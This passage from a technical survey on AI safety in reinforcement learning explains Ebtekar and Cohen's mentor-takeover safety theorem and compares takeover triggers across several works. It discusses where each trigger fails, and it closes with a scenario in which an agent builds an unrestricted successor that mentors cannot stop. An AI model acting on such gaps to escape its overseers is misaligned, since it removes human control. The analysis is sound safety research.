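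This theorem does not stop the agent from going through the wrong door. The shortfall compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's own history. Once the agent is behind that door, the mentor would be stuck there too, so the shortfall is zero from then on. The mistake therefore adds at most 1 to the sum. Protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

**Safety.** Let E be an event that a program can recognize from the history, such as "the agent has just opened door 2", and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

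L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent's own plan never causes E before a mentor has done so. C is a constant that doesn't depend on E or L.

The proof uses environments that behave normally until some program halts and then pay −L forever. The prior includes them all, and past data can't rule out one whose program has not halted yet. If E has just happened for the first time, a short program could have been waiting for exactly that, so these environments have substantial weight. Let m be the probability that a randomly chosen program, reading the history, halts exactly at its current end. The predicted value is then at most

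1 − (L + 1) · c · m,

for a constant c > 0. This is −1 or less whenever m is at least 2/(c(L + 1)), and a mentor takes over. The same calculation applies to the history with a proposed action added, so the agent's plan avoids actions that would complete such an event.

With two doors, the agent starts with an empty history, and some programs halt without reading anything. So if L is large enough, a mentor opens the door.

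The number of safety takeovers is limited because the reward is never actually negative. Each time the agent expects a reward of −L and doesn't receive it, it gives less weight to the environments that predicted it. The expected number of steps that meet the safety condition is at most L · ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), however long the run. In the numerical example above, this bound is about 6.9 million steps.

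Extending the safety guarantee to events with longer descriptions makes the regret bound much larger. Each extra bit doubles the required L, so ten more bits multiply L by about a thousand and the largest terms in the regret bound by about a million. If K(E) + C is 100 bits, L has to be about 10³⁰. The agent is also uncomputable, so any real version would have to approximate it.

### What sets off a takeover

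| Work | Trigger | What the helper must do | Comparator | Number of takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilized Lazy PSRL | The state leaves R | Stabilize every system in the prior's support | Best controller of p′ (bound unproved) | Can grow in proportion to T |
| Kosoy | The proposed action might be a trap | Avoid traps and sometimes act optimally | Best policy for the true system | Order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), with high probability |
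| Plaut and colleagues | No similar advice from a nearby state | Give advice that carries over to similar states | The mentor, in a separate run | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Predicted value of −1 or less, or random exploration | Never be the first to cause the harmful event | Best mentor, from the agent's own history | Order T^(2/3) · log T, mostly for exploration |

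A trigger based on the size of the state can prevent permanent damage if the state grows large before the damage occurs. Suppose the plant in the running example breaks permanently when |x| reaches 10. The earlier bound of ±9.8 for R = [−2, 2] then means that the plant survives 10,000 steps with at least 99% probability. In the hallway, such a trigger would act too late, because the state looks normal until the learner has opened the door.

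Kosoy's trigger can act in the hallway, but only if the hypotheses include the danger. If all the remaining hypotheses allow an action, the learner takes it without asking its advisor, even if they are wrong. When they are right, the learner can go on to outperform the advisor.

The predicted-value trigger doesn't need a list of specific dangers, but it doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent may never reach an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has, even if the outcome is harmless. The mentors must also avoid causing harm, whatever situation the agent has left them in. For example, a mentor might be unable to stop a successor that the agent has already built without the same restrictions.
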